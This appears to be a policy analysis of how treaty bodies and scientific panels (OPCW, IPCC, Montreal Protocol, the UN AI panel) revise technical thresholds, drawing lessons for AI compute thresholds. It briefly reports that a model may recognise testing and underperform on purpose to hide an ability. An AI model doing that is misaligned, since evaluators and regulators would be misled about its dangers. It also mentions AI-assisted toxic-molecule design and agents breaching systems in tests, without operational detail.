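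Amending the Convention itself is hard. One third of the states must first support considering the amendment. A majority of all states must then vote for it with none against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it. *Article XV Amendments* contains a simpler procedure, in paragraphs 4 and 5, for all changes to the schedules and for technical or administrative changes to most other parts of the annexes:

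1. A state sends the Director-General the text of the change and the information needed to judge it. He passes both on to all states and to the Executive Council.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, he evaluates its consequences for the Convention and circulates his findings.
3. Within 90 days of receiving it, the Council recommends that states adopt or reject it.
4. States then have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation takes effect, whether it was for adoption or rejection.
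5. If any state objects, the next session of the Conference decides the matter as one of substance. It seeks consensus and, failing that, can decide by two thirds of the states present and voting.
6. The Director-General notifies all states of the result. An approved change binds every one of them 180 days later, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets a different period.

Under this procedure, a change is adopted if no state objects and goes to a vote if one does. A single state can delay a change but cannot veto it, and no state has to ratify it. Even an uncontested change can take 360 days. If the compute required for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a compute threshold that went through the same steps would be nearly six times too high by the time it applied. The Director-General gets 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the 180 days at the end give governments and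 companies time to prepare, so most of the delay is not for scientific work. An AI agreement could copy the procedure and shorten the periods.

Article XV does not mention the Board or give it a part in these six steps. The Director-General may consult the Board for his evaluation, and its terms of reference provide for this.

### What the Board could not find out about novichoks

The only additions to the schedules so far came after an attempted murder. According to the former Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov, a secret Soviet programme developed the Novichok nerve agents in the last decades of the Cold War. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces how they came to be listed. Kelle, an OPCW policy officer until the end of 2019, wrote the study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

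The Board looked at novichoks in 2011, while preparing for a review of the Convention, but it found nothing it could verify, and the schedules stayed unchanged. Books and articles gave contradictory chemical structures for the agents, and many of those structures had no experimental work behind them. Soviet journals and patents from the 1960s and 1970s described some related compounds without linking them to weapons.

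On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain held Russia responsible, but Russia denied involvement. An OPCW team collected samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. On 2 May the Director-General asked states for information on new types of nerve agent, and he asked the Board for advice.

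Seven years after its first look, the Board still had almost no usable data. It identified several families of chemicals that might be relevant and found no current legitimate use for them. But it could not find verifiable figures on their toxicity, or reliable information on how to detect them, protect inspectors or treat victims. It urged states to share what they knew without helping anyone make the agents. According to Kelle, only Russia publicly acknowledged answering the Director-General's request. It sent scientific papers and patents that had already appeared in political statements suggesting that Western countries had invented novichoks, but the documents did not support that suggestion.

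The Board nevertheless recommended considering whether to add new nerve agents and their precursors to the schedules, though its advice did not include a draft entry for Schedule 1. OPCW dates this advice to 3 July 2018. (One of Kelle's footnotes gives 2019, but his main text places the report three days after a second, fatal poisoning in nearby Amesbury on 30 June 2018.)

Some governments evidently knew more than the Board did. Three months later, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands defined two chemical families in a proposal, and their diplomats said that the Salisbury agent belonged to one of them. The proposal's sample chemicals had never appeared in the open literature on novichoks. They had unusually long carbon chains, possibly to avoid pointing readers to the deadliest members of each family. States had a good reason to keep such knowledge secret, since it could help a poisoner.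 But a panel that depends on volunteered information will know least about the most dangerous cases, and the Board's 25 experts could not make up for the data that states withheld.

### Two proposals and one gavel

Several governments at first expected OPCW officials or scientists to write the amendment. At a Council meeting in April 2018, Italy wanted the OPCW's staff to propose measures "on a scientific basis" with industry and the Board, and Russia recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft decision. Kelle notes that these governments had not fully appreciated that a change needs a formal request from a state. Three states did not make one until October, and Russia followed with a rival package.

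| Date | Proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands | Russian package |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The three states submit it | |
| 30 November 2018 | | Russia submits it |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General finds no obstacle | |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends adoption | |
| 29 January 2019 | | The Director-General finds that one of its five parts does not meet the criteria |
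| 25 February 2019 | | The Council votes to reject it |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the approval | Burundi objects to the rejection |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts it | The Conference adopts the other four parts |
| 7 June 2020 | The change enters into force | The change enters into force |

Kelle gives 20 June for the last step. The correct date is almost certainly 7 June, which appears in the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) and falls 180 days after the Director-General notified states on 10 December 2019.

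The change took 600 days from the first proposal to entry into force. The states and the Director-General used nearly all the time the procedure allowed. The Council acted on the joint proposal on the last of its 90 days. Russia had dissociated itself from the Council's consensus without blocking it, then objected on day 85 of the next 90. Without that objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier.

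The Russian package failed in the Council because of a group of 14 chemicals called formaldoximes. The Director-General's evaluation found that they did not fit the Convention's written guidelines for Schedule 1, which cover criteria including a chemical's toxicity, its past development as a weapon and its lack of peaceful uses. They were also unlikely to have been used in Salisbury, because they should break down quickly in water, while the agent found there was stable. The Council saw no obstacle to the other four parts, but Russia had submitted all five as a package, so all five failed. Russia later dropped the formaldoximes, and the Conference adopted the rest and the joint proposal by consensus at the same time.

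Technical judgement had considerable influence, even though scientists could not propose changes to the list themselves. This worked because the states had already agreed on guidelines for what belongs in Schedule 1, so the evaluators could check the formaldoximes against them. An evaluator of AI thresholds would need similar guidelines, but the EU's instruction to "reflect the state of the art" is much vaguer than those for Schedule 1.

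While the two proposals were deadlocked, several states, including Syria, suggested that the Board review both and work out a compromise. The OPCW records that they were told proposals under Article XV "can only come from States Parties". Chemists with no stake in the dispute could have merged the two texts fairly quickly, since much of the Russian text overlapped with the joint proposal. But the three sponsors had already turned down a combined text from Russia, and Britain was accusing Russia of the poisoning that had prompted the amendment. A compromise from the Board would have drawn its members, whom states nominate, into that quarrel. The OPCW's staff instead held briefings to teach diplomats to read the chemistry, using drawings of molecules, which newcomers found easier than the long chemical names.

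### How wide to draw an entry

The two proposals also defined novichoks differently. The joint proposal covered two broad families, while Russia's version of those families contained only seven chemicals. The joint proposal let four parts of each molecule vary, with up to ten carbon atoms in each part. Kelle estimates that this covers about 3 × 10^11 molecules, even without counting those with ring-shaped side groups. Russia and other critics objected that some of these molecules would not be very toxic.

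The broad definition produces a huge number of false alarms in order to avoid a miss. That was a reasonable choice because the OPCW's staff knew of no industrial or commercial use for any of the chemicals, so hardly any company would have to declare anything. Drafters of an AI threshold cannot count on this, because models just above a compute threshold are usually commercial products.

In August 2020, within three months of the change, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent of the novichok group. An OPCW team analysed samples at Germany's request and found a chemical that was on none of the schedules, even though the new entries covered 300 billion molecules. The agent combined features of two of the new entries but fell under neither. The drafters had allowed for longer and shorter carbon chains, but this agent differed in another part of the molecule.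 A compute threshold has the same weakness, because regulators can lower it and still miss a model that gains its ability from inference.

### The ban that does not need the list

The Navalny agent was nevertheless illegal as a weapon, as novichoks had been before 2020. Article II of the Convention defines every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine or protection, and its type and quantity fit those purposes. Lawyers and diplomats call this the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is on no schedule because water treatment and much of industry depend on it, but under this criterion it is a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb.

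The schedules determine what states routinely declare and what inspectors routinely visit. When they go out of date, the OPCW loses oversight of the missing chemicals, but using those chemicals as weapons is still banned. This is probably one reason the Convention could go 23 years without a change to its lists. It also makes a slow amendment procedure more tolerable than it would be if the ban covered only the listed chemicals.

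The criterion is harder to apply than a list because its central test is intent, which a customs officer cannot determine from a label. Officials who are not chemists may struggle even to tell whether a molecule belongs to one of the broad families in the schedules, and Kelle reports that software to help them still needed development. He argued that states should reaffirm the criterion and clarify that it covers assassinations as well as wars between states. Others have suggested adding more novichok variants to the schedules. This would help inspectors catch up with known agents, but a poisoner could again choose an unlisted one.

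AI rules mostly lack such a backstop. California's duties for frontier models apply only above the compute threshold, and the European Commission's power to classify dangerous models below its own threshold helps only if someone notices them. A general ban modelled on the Convention would also be hard to apply to AI, because a developer may train a model for ordinary work and discover afterwards, or never, that it can help build a weapon. Chemists rarely have this problem, since a nerve agent becomes a weapon through someone's purpose. A general-purpose rule for AI would have to depend on what the developer knew or should have tested for, which would again require capability thresholds.

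### AI and the next unlisted chemical

AI is likely to make lists of chemicals go out of date faster. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described changing software for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic. These included the nerve agent VX, which is in Schedule 1, and many new molecules that the software predicted to be deadlier. The team made none of them, and some would surely turn out to be harmless or impossible to produce, but a poisoner would need only one that works.

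The Board recommended in 2024 that the OPCW study AI, and the Director-General set up a working group on it from 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), in March 2026. It concluded that AI already speeds up the search for ways to make a chemical and helps predict its toxicity. The same tools could help the OPCW anticipate threats that the schedules do not explicitly cover, or help someone with less time and expertise design a poison. The group was also concerned about automated laboratories that people can operate remotely. As these spread, inspectors may be unable to rely on some of the usual signs of a weapons programme, such as the presence of skilled chemists.

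The group made recommendations on monitoring AI, outreach, verification, the OPCW's own readiness and help for member states, but none on revising the schedules. It concluded that, at the current pace, no single assessment with an end date would be enough, and recommended that the OPCW keep monitoring the field through regular staff assessments, expert meetings or small groups drawn from the Board. Such monitoring could warn governments of a dangerous new family of chemicals before anyone uses it, which the Board could not do with novichoks in 2011. A state would still have to propose adding that family to a schedule.

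## The IPCC and government-approved assessment

The IPCC involves governments from the first outline of a report to the last sentence of its summary, whereas the OPCW's Board writes its reports in closed session and hands them to a Director-General. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. The Panel itself is an assembly of government delegates, and scientists write its reports. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows environmental talks, the IPCC has 195 member countries and does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess what others have published.

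The IPCC assesses the science, and governments endorse the result. Two examples from climate policy show how far this helps when a rule needs revising: the limit on global warming and the factor used to convert methane emissions into their carbon dioxide equivalent.

### From outline to approved summary

A full assessment normally has three volumes, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to limit emissions. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a meeting of experts drafts an outline, and governments then decide whether they want the report and, if so, agree on its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau for each volume chooses among them, seeking a balance of regions and scientific views.

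IPCC authors write a first draft from the published literature, and other experts normally have eight weeks to comment on it. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on a second draft. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that the authors deal with the comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Governments also comment in writing on the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the part that ministers are most likely to read. Their delegates then meet the authors and approve the summary line by line.

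Governments give the chapters a weaker endorsement, called acceptance, which means that they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line (IPCC, 2024). The summary has to agree with the chapters, and the authors attend the session to make sure it does. Sometimes they have to edit a chapter afterwards to match the approved summary.

Delegates try to reach consensus. If they fail, the IPCC's principles (2013) provide for recording the differing views, so no country has a formal veto over a report. In practice, delegates usually keep negotiating until nobody objects, often through the night, and a determined minority can considerably influence the wording of a sentence.

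### Why the IPCC does not recommend policies

The IPCC was not initially neutral on policy. The UN General Assembly's *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), the resolution endorsing the panel, called for a review with "recommendations" on possible responses and on elements of a future climate convention. One working group for the first report in 1990 therefore debated policy options.

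Several developing countries objected to letting the IPCC design the climate regime, because participants from rich countries greatly outnumbered theirs. In December 1990 the UN General Assembly gave the negotiations to a separate committee, which wrote the UN climate convention of 1992, while the IPCC continued to assess the science. Its reports have since had to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning that the panel may describe the consequences of choices but not recommend one. The rule thus protects countries with few scientists from those with many. An AI panel would probably face the same demand, because a handful of countries host the leading developers and much of the expertise.

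Governments disagree about where description ends and prescription begins. In 2001, IPCC authors published a chart, nicknamed the "burning embers", whose bars turn from white to red as warming makes different kinds of harm more severe. The 1992 convention aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and the chart was meant to help governments judge for themselves what was dangerous. An American government reviewer thought even this was close to prescription, while others found the chart far too cautious. A German reviewer of the next version wanted more about 2°C as a limit. At a session in 2014, Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines from a later version so that it would look neutral. A chart of risk against training compute with a line at 10^25 operations would probably cause similar arguments.

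### How the IPCC states confidence

IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how well studies agree. If they can estimate a probability, they use terms with fixed numerical meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

This vocabulary lets the IPCC give numbers without choosing a policy. In 2013 it published three limits on total carbon dioxide emissions since industrialisation for keeping warming below 2°C, after allowing for other gases. The limit was about 900 billion tonnes of carbon for a better than one-in-three chance of success, 820 billion for better than even odds, and 790 billion for a better than two-in-three chance. Governments could see how much further they would have to limit emissions for a better chance of success.

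An AI panel could present compute thresholds in the same way, each with the probability that a model with a given dangerous ability would fall below it. The panel would then be acting as Pielke's honest broker, and a government that wanted a single figure could choose a probability and use the corresponding threshold.

### What approval buys and what it costs

The main benefit of approval is political, because a government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the work of foreign scientists. Mach, Freeman and colleagues, who studied successive drafts of IPCC summaries, write that scientists and governments jointly own the resulting knowledge. They found that summaries usually grew by 17% to 53% during government review and approval, as people added examples and qualifications.

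Delegates sometimes cut politically sensitive passages instead. In Berlin in April 2014, they could not agree on figures comparing the emissions of richer and poorer groups of countries, so they removed the figures from the summary but left them in the underlying report. Delegates can also weaken the wording. In March 2023, they spent a week on the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report, and the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among those that weakened its message, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

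Delegates can drop a figure from the summary more easily than they can change it, because the chapters still contain the original. An AI panel that worked like this would be more likely to publish a summary with no threshold than one with a false threshold.

Approval also takes time. The sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, and governments have been arguing since 2024 about when the seventh should end. Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three volumes by 2028, when countries complete the second "global stocktake", a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reported that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resist this schedule. They argue that more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviews and let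 more countries take part.

Carbon Brief reported that the timetable was not on the provisional agenda for a March 2026 session in Bangkok until several countries objected. In October, governments met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They also failed to agree on a budget, which Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) had noted in March was already under pressure from the US withdrawal.

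*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules still under consideration. They would deliver the first volume in April or May 2028 and the last between September 2028 and July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest schedule would deliver only one of the three volumes in time.

Governments resumed the session online in early December. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), they agreed on a budget for 2027 but deferred the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the volume on physical science, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" because work would continue only under very difficult conditions. In April the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision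 before the end of 2026. Publication by then no longer looks possible. Governments can therefore limit a report's influence by controlling when it appears, even if they dispute none of its findings.

### Who chose 1.5°C

At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, heads of government settled on keeping global warming below 2°C. They also agreed to review that limit, because small island and least developed states believed they needed a 1.5°C limit to survive (Climate Analytics, *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue*, 2015). Governments formalised the review at Cancun the following year.

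As part of the review, governments questioned scientists directly in a "structured expert dialogue" from June 2013 to February 2015. UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), by the two people who ran the dialogue for the UN climate convention, records 60 presentations by 53 experts and about 260 questions from governments. It summarises the findings in ten messages, whose headlines the IPCC (2016) also lists. One is that judging whether the limit is adequate requires value judgements as well as risk assessments. Another is that 2°C should be seen as a "defence line". The last is that the science on 1.5°C was less robust, but that it would still be better to push the defence line as low as possible.

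That advice is close to a recommendation, and it came from a forum that the treaty's parties had set up, outside the IPCC's reports. Governments disagreed about what to do with it. Chiew reported from Bonn in June 2015, in *2013-2015 review*, that some countries warned against picking and choosing from the findings.

The dialogue nevertheless fed into the draft decision for the Paris summit that December, according to the background to the IPCC's *Special Report* on 1.5°C. In the Paris Agreement, governments aimed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They requested a full scientific report on the lower number only after setting these aims, inviting the IPCC to deliver it in 2018. The IPCC accepted in April 2016.

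In South Korea on 6 October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's 1.5°C report after a week of arguments over issues such as equity and gaps in knowledge. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) describes these arguments. The report projected large differences between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. For example, coral reefs would decline by a further 70% to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. To keep to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

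Vulnerable states proposed the number, governments negotiated it into a treaty, and scientists then worked out what it would take to meet it. Their work was influential, since many governments have adopted net-zero targets for around 2050. But it could not determine how much harm to low-lying islands was acceptable.

Some governments distanced themselves from the report after approving its summary. At the climate summit in Katowice in December 2018, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The final text welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it. All four countries had been members of the IPCC when it approved the summary by consensus two months earlier, though the United States had declared at the time that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Joint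 ownership is therefore weaker than the term suggests, although the dispute was about how to acknowledge the report and changed none of its figures.

### The methane factor

The number that converts methane into carbon dioxide is more like a compute threshold than the temperature limit is. It is a technical figure inside a rule, and scientists re-estimate it every few years. Countries report different greenhouse gases on a single scale by multiplying each by its global warming potential:

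factor for methane = heating effect of 1 tonne of methane over 100 years / heating effect of 1 tonne of carbon dioxide over 100 years

The IPCC has revised the factor repeatedly, partly because it learned more about methane's indirect effects and partly because estimates for carbon dioxide, the reference gas, also changed. The dates below come from the IPCC reports and from decisions by the parties to the treaties.

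| IPCC report | Factor | Decision by treaty parties | Years from report to decision | First required use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, November 1995 | 21 | Kyoto, December 1997 | 2 | Kyoto targets for 2008–2012 |
| Third, January 2001 | 23 | None | – | – |
| Fourth, February 2007 | 25 | Durban, December 2011 | 4.8 | Kyoto targets from 2013; national inventories from 2015 |
| Fifth, September 2013 | 28 | Katowice, December 2018 | 5.2 | Paris Agreement reports due by the end of 2024 |

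The methane value of 28 was more than eleven years old by the time countries had to use it. The IPCC had replaced it in August 2021 with 29.8 for methane from fossil sources and 27.0 for other methane.

Governments had a reason to delay adopting revised factors for converting methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane a year. If each tonne of methane counts as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the country's total is 142 million tonnes. If it counts as 28, the total is 156 million, almost 10% more, although the country's emissions have not changed. A country that was just meeting its target would miss it. The Kyoto Protocol therefore applies a revised factor only to targets set after the revision. AI developers would want similar protection for training runs already under way, but those last months rather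 than years.

The delay did little harm because the factor rose by only a third in 18 years. If the required compute fell sixfold each year, a compute threshold would be a third too high after about two months.

The factor also depends on the period over which warming is counted, because methane warms the air strongly but lasts only about 12 years. The fifth assessment gave 28 over 100 years and 84 over 20, and stated that there is no scientific basis for preferring 100 years to other periods. Governments chose 100 years at Kyoto and have left the calculation to scientists ever since. A threshold panel could work the same way if governments first decided how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a miss.

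At Katowice, governments decided that a later IPCC value would count only once they had agreed to it. They could have written into the rules that the latest IPCC value always applies, which would in effect have let the IPCC adopt revisions.

Governments gave the IPCC more power over methods. It publishes guidelines for estimating national emissions, and the Paris Agreement's rules require countries to use the 2006 edition. Governments seem more willing to let a panel prescribe how to count emissions than how much to emit. They might be just as willing to accept standard methods for counting training compute or testing for a dangerous ability, and regulators could not compare models across borders without such methods.

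### How the ozone treaty revises its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a faster way to turn assessments into binding limits. Article 6 requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. There are now three panels, covering the science of ozone, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The third draws heavily on engineers from companies that make or use the controlled chemicals, which gives it access to knowledge that academic journals lack.

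Article 2, paragraph 9, lets the parties "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls, on the basis of these assessments:

1. A party proposes an adjustment, and the treaty's secretariat sends the text to all parties at least six months before they meet.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. As a last resort they can vote, and the adjustment then needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
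3. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it. It normally enters into force six months after the official notice, and nobody has to ratify it.

The double majority prevents either group from imposing limits on the other, but a single country can still be outvoted.

The first use of this power shows how much time it saves. The original treaty required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. In 1989 the first panels reported that this would not stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. In London in June 1990, the parties adjusted the limits to end production and consumption by 2000, with exceptions for the basic needs of developing countries. The adjustment entered into force in March 1991. At the same meeting, the parties added new chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride,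 through an amendment, which did not enter into force until August 1992 and bound only the countries that ratified it.

An AI agreement could make the same distinction. Parties could adjust a compute threshold by vote, while extending the rules to inference, which the original text did not cover, would need ratification. But an ordinary adjustment requires six months' notice and another six months before it enters into force. That takes about a year, as an uncontested change to the chemical schedules can, so an AI agreement would again need shorter periods.

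Only a party can propose adjustments, so the panels cannot. They still had more direct influence on ozone limits than the IPCC has on climate limits, probably because the parties had already agreed on the purpose. The preamble to the 1987 treaty stated that the ultimate objective was to eliminate ozone-depleting substances, so the panels mainly had to advise on how fast that could be done. AI agreements have no comparable objective yet.

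### The debate over an IPCC for AI

In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They wanted an independent, expert-led body to inform governments about what AI systems can do and where they are heading.

The best reason to copy the IPCC is that governments are more likely to act on evidence they helped commission and review. This matters most for countries without leading AI developers, which would otherwise have to trust American and Chinese companies or a few rich governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), by a former negotiator for developing countries, describes a dilemma in which governments can damage a panel's credibility by interfering too much but may ignore its findings if it works in isolation.

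The IPCC process is too slow for revising a compute threshold. A full assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and even the special report on 1.5°C took two and a half years from acceptance to approval. The IPCC can also issue technical papers, which governments review but do not approve, but these cannot bring in new evidence because IPCC procedures restrict them to material already in its reports. The UN's AI panel avoids some of this delay by reporting every year and involving governments less.

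A second difficulty is that by the time researchers have studied a model and a journal has reviewed their paper, developers have usually released a better one. The IPCC lets authors use sources without peer review, and even unpublished material, if they justify it. Under the same rules, an AI panel could cite developers' own safety reports. But IPCC reviewers must be able to see the unpublished sources, and a developer would be unlikely to release confidential test results to hundreds of reviewers. Climate scientists rarely have this problem, because universities and public agencies collect most of their data.

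Consensus is harder to defend because governments negotiate the summary, which is the part that people read. A legislator who wants to revise a threshold needs a clear statement there. The countries that host the largest AI developers have the most to lose from a low threshold, and they could object to such a statement. The usual reply is that governments leave the chapters to the scientists, but that helps specialists more than legislators.

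Researchers brought together by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested in 2024 that an independent group of scientists report quickly on AI risks while the UN ran a slower, more inclusive process. Governments could use the slower process to approve the parts of a threshold rule that rarely change, such as its purpose, the acceptable balance of misses and false alarms, and the method for counting operations. The scientists could then re-estimate the threshold every few months without asking delegates to approve each sentence.

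## The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts can issue a short brief within weeks and a longer report every year without government approval, so they avoid the delays that make the IPCC too slow for compute thresholds. But the Assembly asked them to summarise research without prescribing policy, and no international agreement yet contains a threshold for them to revise.

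### A mandate to summarise

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), sets the panel's tasks. The panel must write an annual summary report that synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Like the IPCC's reports, it must be policy-relevant without being prescriptive. The panel can add thematic briefs on narrower subjects when it considers them necessary. Its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel also presents each annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and other groups that lasts up to two days. The resolution limits all this work to non-military AI.

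The panel has only the first of the five roles, which is to assess. It can publish a brief about a dangerous model, but nobody has to respond. By contrast, the EU's AI Office must respond to an alert from the EU's scientific panel.

The mandate still allows useful work on thresholds. The UN panel could compare the published estimates of how fast the compute required for a given capability falls, and explain why they differ so much. Testing models to find out which are dangerous would fall outside the mandate, because the resolution provides only for synthesis and analysis of existing research.

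Countries disagreed about how far governments should be involved in the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the dispute for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies.

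### Forty members and four donors

The Secretary-General drew up a list of candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. China, Germany and the United States have two of the 40 members each, and the other 34 each come from a different country. The United States thus has 5% of the seats but about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. This distribution makes it hard to argue that the leading AI powers dominate the panel, but it also means that most members work far from the laboratories whose models a threshold would cover.

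The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote. In February 2026 it approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and the other 74 member states abstaining or not voting. The American delegate objected that the panel overreached the UN's mandate. A majority can evidently appoint such a panel over American opposition, but it would be much harder to make a threshold effective over that opposition.

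The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat. According to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to give that office the task and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies, several of which compete for influence over AI. Staff from some of those agencies now help. The resolution provides for this support only "within existing resources", so the panel depends on voluntary contributions for much else. In its first report, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. In June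 2026, Bengio asked member states to pay for more in-person meetings.

### What the first report found about thresholds

The panel first met in March 2026 and completed a report by 1 July, after a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online meetings. It called the report preliminary (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The first full annual report is due in time for the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

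Thresholds are a small part of the panel's work. Its seven working groups cover subjects from agriculture to child safety. *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* (Johnson, 2026) reported that panel member Sonia Livingstone spoke about sexual deepfakes of children when she presented findings at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. With so many subjects to cover, the panel may not have time to re-estimate a compute threshold every few months unless it creates a group to do so.

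The report addresses capability thresholds. Leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed certain levels of risk, but they define those levels themselves, and there are no standard tests or outside checks. The panel considers methods for evaluating AI "critically underdeveloped" and says the institutions that could test models independently are at an early stage.

Tests become too easy as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse on purpose. A model that hides an ability looks safer than it is, so a panel counting the dangerous models below a threshold would tend to count too few.

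The panel also concluded that evaluators should test the whole system that people use, including its tools and surroundings, not just the model. This complicates the use of compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of compute used to train the model. Two companies could give the same model very different tools, and only one of the resulting systems might be dangerous, even though both have the same training compute.

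AI also progresses too quickly for a yearly report to be a good basis for revisions. The panel cites research finding that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 3.3 to 8 in the twelve months between reports.

The panel says policymakers face an evidence dilemma. They can act now on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. Biological and chemical weapons are an example. The panel found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise people need to make biological agents, but it could not draw confident conclusions about how large the risk is. Anthropic and OpenAI both have capability thresholds for these weapons, so the panel can offer little firm guidance on some of the most important thresholds.

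### Where consensus leads

Ressa told the General Assembly on 19 June that scientists from 40 different contexts "build toward the center" to reach agreement, and that governments should take the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). If the panel chose a compute threshold in the same way, the result would probably be close to the highest figure any member preferred, because the least worried member would have to agree to each reduction.

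The published text represents a "broad consensus" that does not commit each member to every point, and it does not show how far apart the members were. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements among scientists. They asked the panel to present competing views and to use calibrated terms for uncertainty, much as the IPCC does. This matters more for a threshold than for most findings, because a government that sees only an agreed figure of 10^25 cannot tell whether nearly all the members preferred it or whether they split between 10^24 and 10^26.

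The panel has interpreted the ban on prescriptions fairly loosely. The report states that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems and that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, require action. It also calls a UN platform for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". IPCC delegates would probably have argued over such sentences, but no government approves the UN panel's text, so its members decide for themselves what counts as a prescription.

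A July article in Tech Policy Press criticised the panel for describing how a few companies control computing power, data and talent without recommending reforms to redistribute that control. The resolution would make such a recommendation difficult, but the complaint shows that neutrality also draws criticism, because people who consider the present distribution of power unfair do not regard a report that proposes no change to it as neutral.

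Tucker and colleagues had a different concern. They thought the report's portrayal of existing rules, including the EU's AI Act, as unfit for the most advanced models could push governments towards improvised interventions. Their example is an American export-control order in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. Officials imposed and lifted the order at their own discretion. A threshold with a regular revision procedure is one alternative to such orders, since developers can at least find out in advance whether a rule applies to them.

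### Two months from disclosure to brief

The panel's first thematic brief tested how fast it could work. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published its brief 62 days later, on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

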